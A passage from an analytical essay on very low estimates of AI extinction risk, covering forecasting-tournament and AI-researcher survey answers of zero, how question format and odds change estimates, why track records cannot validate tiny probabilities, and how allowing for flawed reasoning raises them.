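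Marcus is more worried about catastrophe than extinction and thinks it "a lot" more likely, but he gives no probability for either. He defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills 1 per cent or more of the population, which is a tenth of the XPT's threshold. In one of his examples, criminals betting on a fall in share prices use AI to shut down the American power grid and the internet. The United States wrongly blames Russia, and the two countries go to war.

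*Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023) quotes Gary Marcus as unconcerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. Shapira advertised a 2025 debate, *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, as a dispute over whether the probability is about 50 per cent or below 1 per cent. The lower figure was presumably meant to represent Marcus's view, but the wording is that of Shapira, the host. Marcus has argued against treating the risk as small enough to ignore.

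Tyler Cowen, who also teaches at George Mason, argued for agnosticism in a March 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, but said the same of every other future anyone might imagine. Doom could happen in many ways, however, so it can be fairly likely overall even though every detailed story about the next century is improbable.

People often cite Daron Acemoglu of MIT as a sceptic because he forecast in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by less than 1 per cent over ten years. He gave no probability of catastrophe in that forecast, and one can't be calculated from an estimate of economic gains.

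The most explicit refusal to estimate the risk is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasion. If these probabilities are as unreliable as they say, a sceptic can't use a very low estimate either.

Someone who refuses to give a probability can still be compared with the cutoffs if they say which side they are on. *Munk AI debate*, an essay on a public debate in which LeCun took the sceptical side, says that what matters is whether the chance of extinction within 50 years is more like "over 10 per cent" or "1-in-a-gazillion". The writer believes the former. But several of the sceptics' figures, such as 0.1 per cent and "under 1 per cent", lie between the two, so people who hold them don't have to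 choose either.

### What the economists' reasons can support

Economists' arguments for a low risk support a ceiling of 1 per cent better than one of one in a million. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave, on average, an 11 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would be as important as the rise of humans. An economist who accepts that figure can put the risk from such an AI below 1 per cent if they think it would cause a catastrophe in fewer than one in 11 cases. To put the risk below one in a million, they must think it would do so in fewer than one in 110,000 cases.

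One reason for optimism is that new technology spreads slowly. Hanson extrapolates from how fast machines have replaced human workers and says that human-level AI could be a hundred years away. Shapira objects in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024) that job replacement lags behind technical progress. Self-driving cars, for example, drove well in San Francisco before they had replaced many drivers. Hanson is also unusual in expecting such a long wait, since the median expert on the institute's panel gives an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists.

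Even if Hanson is right, delay lowers the risk by 2100 but does little to reduce it after that. If he gave human-level AI a 5 per cent chance of arriving this century and a one-in-ten chance of then causing a catastrophe, his total would be 0.5 per cent. To get below one in a million with the same one-in-ten chance, he would have to put the chance of its arrival this century below 1 in 100,000, and an extrapolation of job statistics can't support a figure that low. According to Shapira, Hanson also expects the world economy eventually to double every two months instead of every 15 years. It would then grow 64-fold in a year, which would leave people very little time to react.

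A second argument is that society adapts. Smith observes that the American authorities began to watch purchases of explosive fertiliser only after Timothy McVeigh used it in a bombing. He therefore finds small misbehaviour by AI agents reassuring, because each incident is a warning. The argument depends on small disasters coming before large ones, so it fails if the first serious incident is an engineered plague, which is what Smith fears most. He accepts the argument but still puts the risk of extinction or collapse at 10 per cent.

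Bottlenecks are the steps in a process that AI can't speed up. If AI made nine-tenths of a job instantaneous and left the remaining tenth alone, the whole job would go only ten times faster. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of explosive growth. It bears less directly on catastrophe, because an economy needs almost everything to work, while an attacker may need only one thing to work. The important bottleneck for Smith is biological, and he says he would lower his estimate if shown that making a sufficiently deadly virus will always be extremely hard. Such evidence could bring a person's estimate below 1 per cent. It would have to be remarkably good to bring the estimate down to one in a million, and it would cover only catastrophes caused by such a virus.

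Hanson also argues that billions of AIs will compete with one another as companies do, so no single system could take over. One commenter on the debate replied that tens of millions of people cooperate as a country, and saw no reason why AIs should always counteract one another. Competition also gives little protection against misuse, because more AIs mean more chances for someone, such as an angry teenager, to use one to cause harm. If the older reports of Hanson's figures are accurate, he recognised this limit, since he gave 1 per cent to a takeover by one group's AI and up to 50 per cent to AI disasters in general.

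Adaptation, bottlenecks and competition probably wouldn't fail independently, so multiplying their chances of failure would probably understate the risk. An economist who was 99 per cent sure that each would prevent a catastrophe would get one in a million that way (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But an AI that could run laboratories and companies without human help would remove many bottlenecks, shorten the time for adaptation and make it easier for one system to get ahead of its rivals. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of such an AI, and a 1 in 10 chance that it would cause a catastrophe, the risk is at least 1 in 1,000.

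## How many respondents answer zero or nearly zero

In the XPT, 7 of 163 forecasters put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly 0, and about 15 put it below one in a million. Zeros are far more common in surveys of AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a quarter of respondents gave a 0 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction. Much of that difference is probably due to the form the researchers filled in. Some of the zeros in both studies also seem to stand for small positive probabilities.

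### The answers in the tournament

Six of the seven zeros came from superforecasters, or 6.8 per cent of the 88 who answered. Only one of the 75 or so other participants gave a 0. The smallest answer above 0, also from a superforecaster, was about 1 in 100 billion. The superforecasters had the same background material and were forecasting the same event by the same date, yet their non-zero answers span eleven orders of magnitude, about the same range as between Buffon's cutoff and Monton's.

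Among the 156 people who gave non-zero answers, the 5th percentile is just under one in a million, so about eight of them answered below that level. Adding the seven who answered zero brings the total to about 15, or 9 per cent of all respondents.

Thorstad's 2 in 10 million would not be among the lowest tenth of the superforecasters' answers, so at least nine of the 88 must have given estimates about as low or lower. The comparison is loose because his figure concerns a different event and an earlier date. But it suggests that his estimate, which is thousands of times lower than that of any other named reviewer of Carlsmith's paper, would not have stood out much in the tournament.

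The table counts the answers below each line. Where it gives a range, the known medians and percentiles limit the number without fixing it.

| AI extinction by 2100 | Everyone (163) | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 7 (4.3%) | 6 (6.8%) | 0 or 1 |
| Below Monton's cutoff, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 7 (4.3%) | 6 (6.8%) | 0 or 1 |
| Below Borel's cutoff, one in a million | about 15 (9%) | 9 to 14 (10–16%) | at most 2 (7%) |
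| Below Buffon's cutoff, 1 in 10,000 | at least 15 (9%) | 9 to 44 (10–50%) | at most 2 (7%) |
| Below 1% | at most 85 (52%) | at least 44 (50%) | at most 14 (48%) |

Only the zeros among the tournament's estimates of AI extinction by 2100 fall below Monton's cutoff. The lowest positive estimate, 1 in 100 billion, is 20,000 times as high as the cutoff. Nicolaus Bernoulli's cutoff of 1 in 32 is so high that even the AI experts' median estimate, 3 per cent, falls just below it.

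Of the 29 AI experts, 27 gave answers for 2100 between about 1 in 1,000 and near-certainty, and the other two gave answers that were orders of magnitude lower. Very low answers were therefore rare among the people who knew most about AI. Readers who distrust the AI experts, perhaps because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, will give this less weight.

All these counts would be much higher for an earlier deadline. The superforecasters' median for 2030 equals Borel's cutoff, so at least half of them were at or below it for that date, compared with at most 16 per cent for 2100. The AI experts also disagreed more about 2030 than about 2100, and their answers for 2030 spread over about ten orders of magnitude.

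### What a zero can mean

Few forecasters who answered 0 can have meant literally that the event is impossible. The XPT also asked about other dangers, and ten of 161 people gave 0 for extinction from nuclear weapons, nine of 159 for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, and five of 157 for extinction from any cause.

The five people who gave 0 for extinction from any cause were all superforecasters. A forecaster can't sensibly believe that extinction is impossible, since large asteroids do sometimes hit the Earth, and these five presumably know this. They probably meant that the number was too small to be worth writing down. Anyone who gives 0 for all causes together must also give 0 for AI, so if these five were consistent, they are five of the six superforecasters who gave 0 for AI. Their zeros for AI would then reflect a habit of rounding down all extinction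 risks, and would be little evidence of what they thought about AI in particular.

Answers of zero are hard to compare with cutoffs because the forecaster may have already applied a cutoff before answering, and nobody else knows which one. For example, a forecaster who thinks the risk is 1 in 50,000, but ignores everything below 1 in 10,000, may well write 0. A reader who prefers Borel's cutoff of one in a million would want to take a risk of 1 in 50,000 into account, but would see only the 0 and dismiss it.

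Zeros can also have a large effect on averages. Analysts who combine probabilities of very different sizes often use the geometric mean, which multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root, so a single 0 makes the mean 0. Without its seven zeros, the XPT's geometric mean for AI extinction by 2100 is about 0.4 per cent. It falls to about 0.3 per cent if each 0 is replaced with one in a million, and to about 0.1 per cent if each is replaced with one in a quadrillion. The result therefore changes by a factor of more than two depending on what the analyst assumes those seven people meant. Analysts can avoid this problem by using the median.

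### Zeros in the surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and the 2023 survey, which had 2,778. For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

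Of the 559 people who answered this question in 2022, about 140 gave the worst outcome a probability of 0 per cent, while nearly half gave it at least 10 per cent. The median was 5 per cent, which doesn't show how divided the answers were. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) shows the whole distribution in a chart with a separate column for every respondent.

Because the answers must add up to 100, tiny probabilities are awkward to enter. A researcher who puts extinction at one in a million has to type 0.0001 in one box and make the other four add up to 99.9999. Most people would type 0 instead. Even a researcher who believed the chance was 1 in 300 might do so. The form could also push some answers up, because a person with no firm opinion may feel that each of the five boxes should contain more than zero.

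Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts part of this. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods, she writes that it wouldn't surprise her if many of the 0 and 1 per cent answers stood for tiny fractions of a per cent. She adds, correctly, that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. But it matters a great deal when counting answers below a cutoff. A 0 might stand for 1 in 1,000, which is ten times Buffon's cutoff, or for one in a billion, which is a thousandth of Borel's.

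Each respondent to the 2023 survey also saw one of three more direct questions about extinction. The most general was how likely future progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in a comparably lasting and severe way. Respondents gave a single probability instead of dividing 100 per cent among several outcomes. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90 per cent of them ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, so at least one researcher in 20 must have answered 0 or a number that rounds to it.

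In the 2023 results for the question with five outcomes, at most 36 per cent of respondents gave 0 to the extremely bad outcome. Grace and colleagues report that 64 per cent gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. The other 36 per cent gave 0 to at least one of the two, but some of them will have ruled out only the extremely good one.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5 to 10 per cent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile of the December 2024 answers was 1 per cent, which means that at most a quarter of the researchers answered below 1 per cent, including any who answered zero.

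| Survey and event | Answers | Zero or near zero | At least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, extremely bad outcome | 559 | 25% answered 0 | 48% | 5% |
| 2023, extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | at most 36% answered 0 | 38% | 5% |
| 2023, extinction or disempowerment, general question | 1,321 | at least 5% answered 0 or nearly 0 | 47% | 5% |
| 2024, extinction or disempowerment, all three questions | 1,489 | at most 25% answered below 1% | 51% | 10% |

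Across the four questions in the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Among the 68 per cent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

A quarter of the 2022 researchers answered 0, compared with at most one of the XPT's 29 AI experts. The researchers' median was higher, however, at 5 per cent against 3, so the zeros don't show that ordinary AI researchers are more sceptical than the specialists who joined the tournament. Unlike the XPT's experts, the researchers had to assume that very capable machines would exist, had no deadline, and could count outcomes other than extinction. All three differences should have made zeros rarer. The five boxes probably explain much of the excess, together with the months XPT participants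 spent on their forecasts and the requirement to explain them in writing. Researchers as a whole may also be more divided than the experts who volunteer for a tournament on human extinction.

Another question gives a rough idea of how many researchers dismiss AI risk. The 2023 survey asked 671 people how far concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven per cent chose "almost entirely" and 44 per cent chose "to a large extent". Someone who chose "almost entirely" may well put the probability of extinction near 0. But the question covered every kind of future risk from AI, so someone could consider most of the concerns mistaken and still worry about one of them.

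Answers in words are even harder to compare with a cutoff. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, in which 64 per cent disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone might call a 1 in 100 chance implausible and still buy insurance against it. In a 2023 survey of the American public by Rethink Priorities, 66 per cent called extinction from AI within ten years "not at all likely", and 46 per cent said the same of the next 50 years. That was the lowest answer available, so it included both people who thought the idea absurd and people who would have said 1 per cent.

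Language models hardly ever give an answer of zero or nearly zero. Kauk put the general extinction question to 241 of them, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. He thinks their answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing. Someone who asks several chatbots, as Noah Smith did, will therefore repeatedly get roughly the median researcher's answer and may never learn that some researchers answer 0.

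### Whether the surveys miss the sceptics

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that people who think the risk negligible are less likely to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives the example of Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He was invited in 2023 but declined after reading the questions, because he thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom. If many others declined for the same reason, the published share of zeros is too low.

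About 17 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part in its 2022 survey, and about 15 per cent took part in 2023. If a quarter of the 2022 respondents answered 0 and nothing is known about the researchers who did not respond, the share of all invited researchers who would answer 0 could be anywhere from 4 to 87 per cent.

The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", so most people who received it had no obvious reason to connect it with extinction. AI Impacts also paid respondents. About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have left because of the questions about extinction. Around 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them would have answered 0, a 25 per cent share would become 36 per cent. That assumption is extreme, because most of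 them had probably left before the third page, where the survey first mentioned extinction.

Some people may also refuse before they open the survey. An informal poll of a dozen or so people suggested to Grace that about 10 per cent of non-respondents might have reasons connected with their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. If it is right, if all those people would have answered 0, and if the other non-respondents resemble the people who took part, the 2022 share of zeros would rise from 25 to about 31 per cent. This seems a more realistic size for the error, although such a small poll is weak evidence.

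Bias is also possible in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could raise or lower the number of zeros, since a person who expects AI to become extremely powerful may find both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes more likely. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, and their median risk estimates were higher than others', so more responses from them would probably have reduced the share of low answers. Women were also less likely to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

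Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't generally answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey therefore attracts more junior people. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes, so a skew toward junior people probably matters less than she feared, at least for the typical answer.

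AI Impacts' best reply is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment. Enthusiasts for AI safety therefore can't be responsible for the overall median. This supports the median but doesn't show that the share of zeros is right, because two groups can have the same median while one contains twice as many zeros as the other.

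#### The dispute over the questions

Dietterich objected in particular to questions that tell people to assume machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Not every AI researcher thinks this will happen. Someone who is sure such machines will never exist might put the chance of extinction from them at 0, but might well answer 5 per cent if told to assume they will exist. The assumption therefore probably reduces the number of zeros in the question with five outcomes. It doesn't affect the separate extinction questions, which don't include it.

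Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it. The results suggest that naming a cause would have produced higher estimates. One of the three extinction questions named people's inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. In 2023, 51 per cent of those who saw this version gave at least 10 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the general question, and the medians were 10 and 5 per cent. Respondents gave higher estimates for the narrower event, although it can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, and chance could explain the four-point difference, but the medians differed in the same way in 2022.

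Grace responds to the complaint about framing by noting that AI Impacts deliberately varies the wording to see how much it matters, and that every version has produced a median of at least 5 per cent. She also argues that a survey is the way to test the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it helps less in deciding between 0 and one in a million. Small changes of wording can easily matter more at the bottom of the scale than in the middle, and asking the general public for odds has had very large effects on their answers.

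O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They argue that surveys shouldn't ask for probabilities at all, because this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and conceals how uncertain they are. They instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Three per cent named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent who named malicious use and 9 per cent who named misinformation.

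A researcher who puts extinction at 10 per cent by the end of the century might still worry most about the fake videos already circulating, so the question can't show that 97 per cent of researchers think the risk negligible. The sample also has a non-response problem. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4 per cent, which matches the 4,260 responses that remained for analysis out of 99,516 invitations.

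A survey that requires a probability gives respondents no way to say that the risk can't be estimated. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, because of AI before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called it low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said that far too little is known to make any estimate. When a survey requires a number, some researchers who hold that last view will decline to take part, and others will enter a figure they don't really believe, which could as easily be 50 per cent as 0.

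## How far very small estimates can be trusted

The answer format can change people's probability estimates far more than the five boxes in the AI Impacts surveys did. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 per cent. They then showed the same group ten events with known probabilities and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

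### Percentages and odds

The ten examples included getting tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate for human extinction from any cause fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million, a slightly larger factor of 750,000.

Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, told 80,000 Hours that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2 per cent and 1 in 300,000. If that is right, the examples taught people what small probabilities look like, and their later answers were better. Karger tried the method on his interviewer, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her first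 guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and her second by a factor of about 1.4. The example raised her estimate, which shows that examples of rare events don't always push people towards smaller numbers.

Another explanation is that people picked an answer near the examples they had just seen. In a follow-up survey, the researchers removed the rarest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger pointed out that these respondents might be badly calibrated, or might only have meant that the risk was very low. If they only meant that, their answers depended on where the list ended.

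The choice between percentages and odds may also have its own effect. Percentages usually describe things like elections, where the answer lies between 5 and 95, while odds of one in some large number bring lotteries to mind. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how to present risks, reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20".

To express the same small amount of worry, someone would therefore have to give a lower probability when using odds than when using a percentage. This fits the direction of the result but can hardly explain a factor of 600,000.

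The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so their survey can't separate these explanations. A better experiment would show one group rare events in percentages and another group common events in odds. There is also some reason to doubt both sets of answers. Toby Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone, one in a million per century, is more than ten times the graduates' 1 in 15 million for extinction from every cause, so the lower answer is almost certainly too low. The 5 per cent answer may also be wrong. Many respondents probably had no number in mind, only a feeling that extinction was very unlikely, and turned it into whatever counted as a small number on their form.

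Well-informed people can do this too. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15 per cent. LeCun may have done something similar in the other direction when he compared AI with an asteroid, because starting from a very rare event tends to lead to a very low estimate.

As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be large. If the superforecasters' median fell by half as many orders of magnitude as the public's did, it would drop from 0.38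 per cent to about 5 in a million.

Karger described a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that tests different ways of asking about events whose true frequency the researchers know, such as deaths from lightning. Some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers, but only a few hundred people had taken part. The institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its upcoming work in its 2025 article on the accuracy of the XPT.

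### What a track record can show

People usually judge whether to trust a forecaster by scoring past forecasts, but this works badly for very small probabilities. Two scores are common, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

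Suppose one forecaster puts an event at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10 million.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00000000000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.9999998 | 16.1 |

If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the second forecaster gains one millionth of a point on the Brier score and a thousandth of a point on the logarithmic score. On an everyday question where the event does happen, forecasting 71 per cent instead of 70 gains about 5,900 times as much on the Brier score and 14 times as much on the logarithmic score. Slightly more accurate election forecasts would therefore hide a ten-thousandfold error in an estimate of catastrophe.

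The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters if the event happens, but nobody would be left to calculate it after human extinction. The only other way to compare them is to collect many similar questions. If each forecaster gave the same probability as before to about 3,000 independent events and none happened, that would be good evidence that 1 in 1,000 was too high. It would take about 30 million such events, again with none happening, to support 1 in 10 million equally well.

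In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. Forecaster F always knows and states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, except that G never states a probability below 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of a better logarithmic score than G, and on the order of a trillion for a better Brier score.

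These totals are so high partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck on ordinary questions is much larger than the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, they would agree on 99 out of 100, and the luck on those would cancel out. The total would then be roughly 100,000 questions for either score, which is still more than anyone is likely to answer. If G never went below 1 in 1,000, it would be about ten million.

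Reciprocal scoring in the XPT graded forecasters on how well they predicted other people's answers, so it did not require waiting for an outcome. Forecasters who scored well gave lower estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. The paper suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best.

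That is a reason to prefer 0.4 per cent to 7 per cent, though knowing what other people will say is different from knowing whether they are right. It gives little reason to prefer one in ten million to 0.4 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor add that participants in a future tournament could score well by staying close to the medians published from this one.

### The XPT questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

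| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events that a good forecaster gives a 2 per cent chance will sometimes happen, and these four results are too closely related to count as four separate mistakes. Still, all four errors are in the same direction. They matter for the low extinction estimates because superforecasters gave those estimates partly because they believed very capable AI would take a long time to arrive. Both groups expected much faster progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the error wasn't a general tendency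 to expect too little change.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change scores well on such questions, even without any knowledge of the subject.

The researchers had hoped to use accuracy on these near-term questions to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe. Among the tournament's participants, they found almost no correlation between accuracy and estimates of extinction risk, and none that was statistically significant. In the public sample, more accurate people did tend to give lower risks, but that group was much less accurate overall than the participants. So far, no one can justify relying on a very low estimate, or a high one, by showing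 that the people who gave it are better forecasters.

More questions will resolve in 2030, and the one about extinction will be among the least useful. If humanity survives, the superforecasters, who put the risk at one in a million, will score 0.0002 points better on the logarithmic score than the AI experts, who put it at 0.02 per cent. The question of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists could be much more informative. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent, so if he has affirmed it, the experts will score 2.2 points better, about 11,000 times the difference on the extinction question.

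### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

If a track record can't support a tiny probability, the support has to come from an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report that calculates a risk of one in a billion has really calculated the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

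P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. In the paper's example, the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. This is a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

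Arguments about AI deserve less confidence than that. Suppose that a sceptic's case has a 5 per cent chance of being seriously mistaken, and that the risk of extinction in that event is 1 per cent:

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000

The sceptic's original figure hardly affects the total, which is 5.01 in 10,000 if that figure was one in a million and 5 in 10,000 if it was one in a trillion. Thorstad's figure of 2 in 10 million would become more than 2,000 times larger. An original estimate of 10 per cent would barely change under the assumptions Ord and colleagues used, because they add only one in a million.

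Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often technical work goes wrong. One statistical model suggests that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make errors in 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes, mostly from rounding and copying. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Most of these figures count mistakes of any size, and many mistakes don't change a conclusion. But none of the figures supports relying on a single argument for a probability as low as one in ten million.

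Their main case is the fear that a particle collider might create matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had put the risk from one American collider below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been here to observe it.

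When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier estimate. The case supports the claim that expert safety arguments contain hidden flaws, but it also shows that a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean there is danger.

#### Objections

Allowing for the chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong can lower a moderate estimate as well as raise it. But an estimate of one in ten million is already so close to zero that nearly any figure for the risk if the argument fails will raise it.

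A more serious objection is that the 1 per cent has no more evidence behind it than the figure it replaces. Ord and colleagues admit that people have "very little idea" what the risk would be if a safety argument failed. If the 1 per cent becomes 1 in 100,000, the total in the example falls from 5 in 10,000 to 5 in 10 million. Nothing in the formula favours either value, so it doesn't establish that the risk of AI extinction is at least 5 in 10,000.

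A sensible choice for the missing number is the probability a person would give if they had never heard the argument, or had just learned that it was wrong. With a 5 per cent chance of error, someone who would then accept the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent gets a total of about 2 in 10,000. Someone who would accept the AI experts' 3 per cent gets 15 in 10,000. To keep the total below one in a million, a sceptic would need to put the risk below 1 in 50,000 even after learning that their argument was wrong. Some people may believe this, but they would need a reason other than the original argument.

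A sceptic could also reply that the one-in-a-million estimate already includes the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. If so, correcting for that chance again would count the same doubt twice. This reply works better for forecasters, who are supposed to give their overall opinion, than for estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of premises. But a forecaster who gives this reply is still committed to the same demanding claim about what the risk would be if their reasoning failed.

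Ord and colleagues apply their argument to itself. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take reports at face value, an estimate of one in a billion still rises to about one in ten million. They also deny that their view would forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no known way it could, and holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. People have described ways in which AI could cause extinction, so giving the same answer for AI would require an argument against each of them.

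#### When a tiny probability can be reliable

Some very small probabilities can be trusted. The chance of winning a lottery can be far below one in a million, and people can trust that figure because they know how the draw works. Estimates of asteroid risk are also fairly good. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, which let them work out how often larger ones should occur, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain that data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide.

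Independent arguments also help, because one can hold if the others fail. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that stable ones couldn't lose their electric charge in the way a disaster requires, and that if both claims were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The economists' reasons for optimism about AI (adaptation, bottlenecks and competition) don't combine as well, because a single very capable system might overcome all three.

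### Averaging different estimates

A person doesn't need to find a flaw in their own argument to run into this problem. They only need to think that someone who disagrees might be right. Suppose a sceptic puts AI extinction at one in ten million but gives a 1 per cent weight to the AI experts' median of 3 per cent. The average is

0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

This is the same formula, with the weight on the other view replacing the chance of error. To get an average below one in a million, the sceptic would have to give the experts' view a weight below 1 in 30,000. That is a lot of confidence to have about a disputed question outside mathematics.

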